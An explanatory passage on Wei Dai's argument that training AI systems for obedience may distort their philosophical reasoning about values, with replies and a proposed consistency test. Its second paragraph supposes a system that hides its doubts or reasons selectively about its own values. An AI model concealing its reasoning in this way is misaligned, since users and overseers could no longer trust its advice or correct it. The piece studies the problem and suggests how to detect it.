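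Dai also doubts that developers can easily train a system to be both obedient and good at philosophy. He argues that nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about that and about whether serving human wishes is right. If moral realism is true, those wishes may conflict with what is objectively right. If a being's real values are the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, an AI system's real values might differ from any human's. Training that rewards a system for being sure it should serve people could therefore suppress or distort its reasoning about these questions.

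He describes several possible results. A system might adopt a strong form of anti-realism, because that view fits best with being certain that obedience isn't wrong. It might profess uncertainty but avoid applying it to its own values, or it might hide its doubts. The first result would be especially bad for the confident thinker, because the system might assure her that there is nothing for her to be wrong about.

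This argument concerns what training could do, not experimental results, and Dai says he is still unsure how much weight to give it. One reply is that developers could divide the work between two kinds of system. Some would do philosophical research and have no goals of their own that the conclusions could threaten, while others would follow instructions and not do philosophy. It is unclear whether developers can keep the two apart, since an instruction-following system has to draw on the research to give good advice about values.

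Uncertainty about ethics doesn't always make someone unreliable. A doctor may be unsure which moral theory is true and still firmly respect her patients' refusals, because she thinks overruling them would be riskier. An AI system could in principle serve people for a similar reason. Developers could look for the distortion Dai fears by asking a system about moral realism in a discussion of Plato and again in a discussion of whether it should obey its users. If the arguments were the same but the system was much more confident in the second discussion that realism is false, developers would have a reason to distrust its advice about values.
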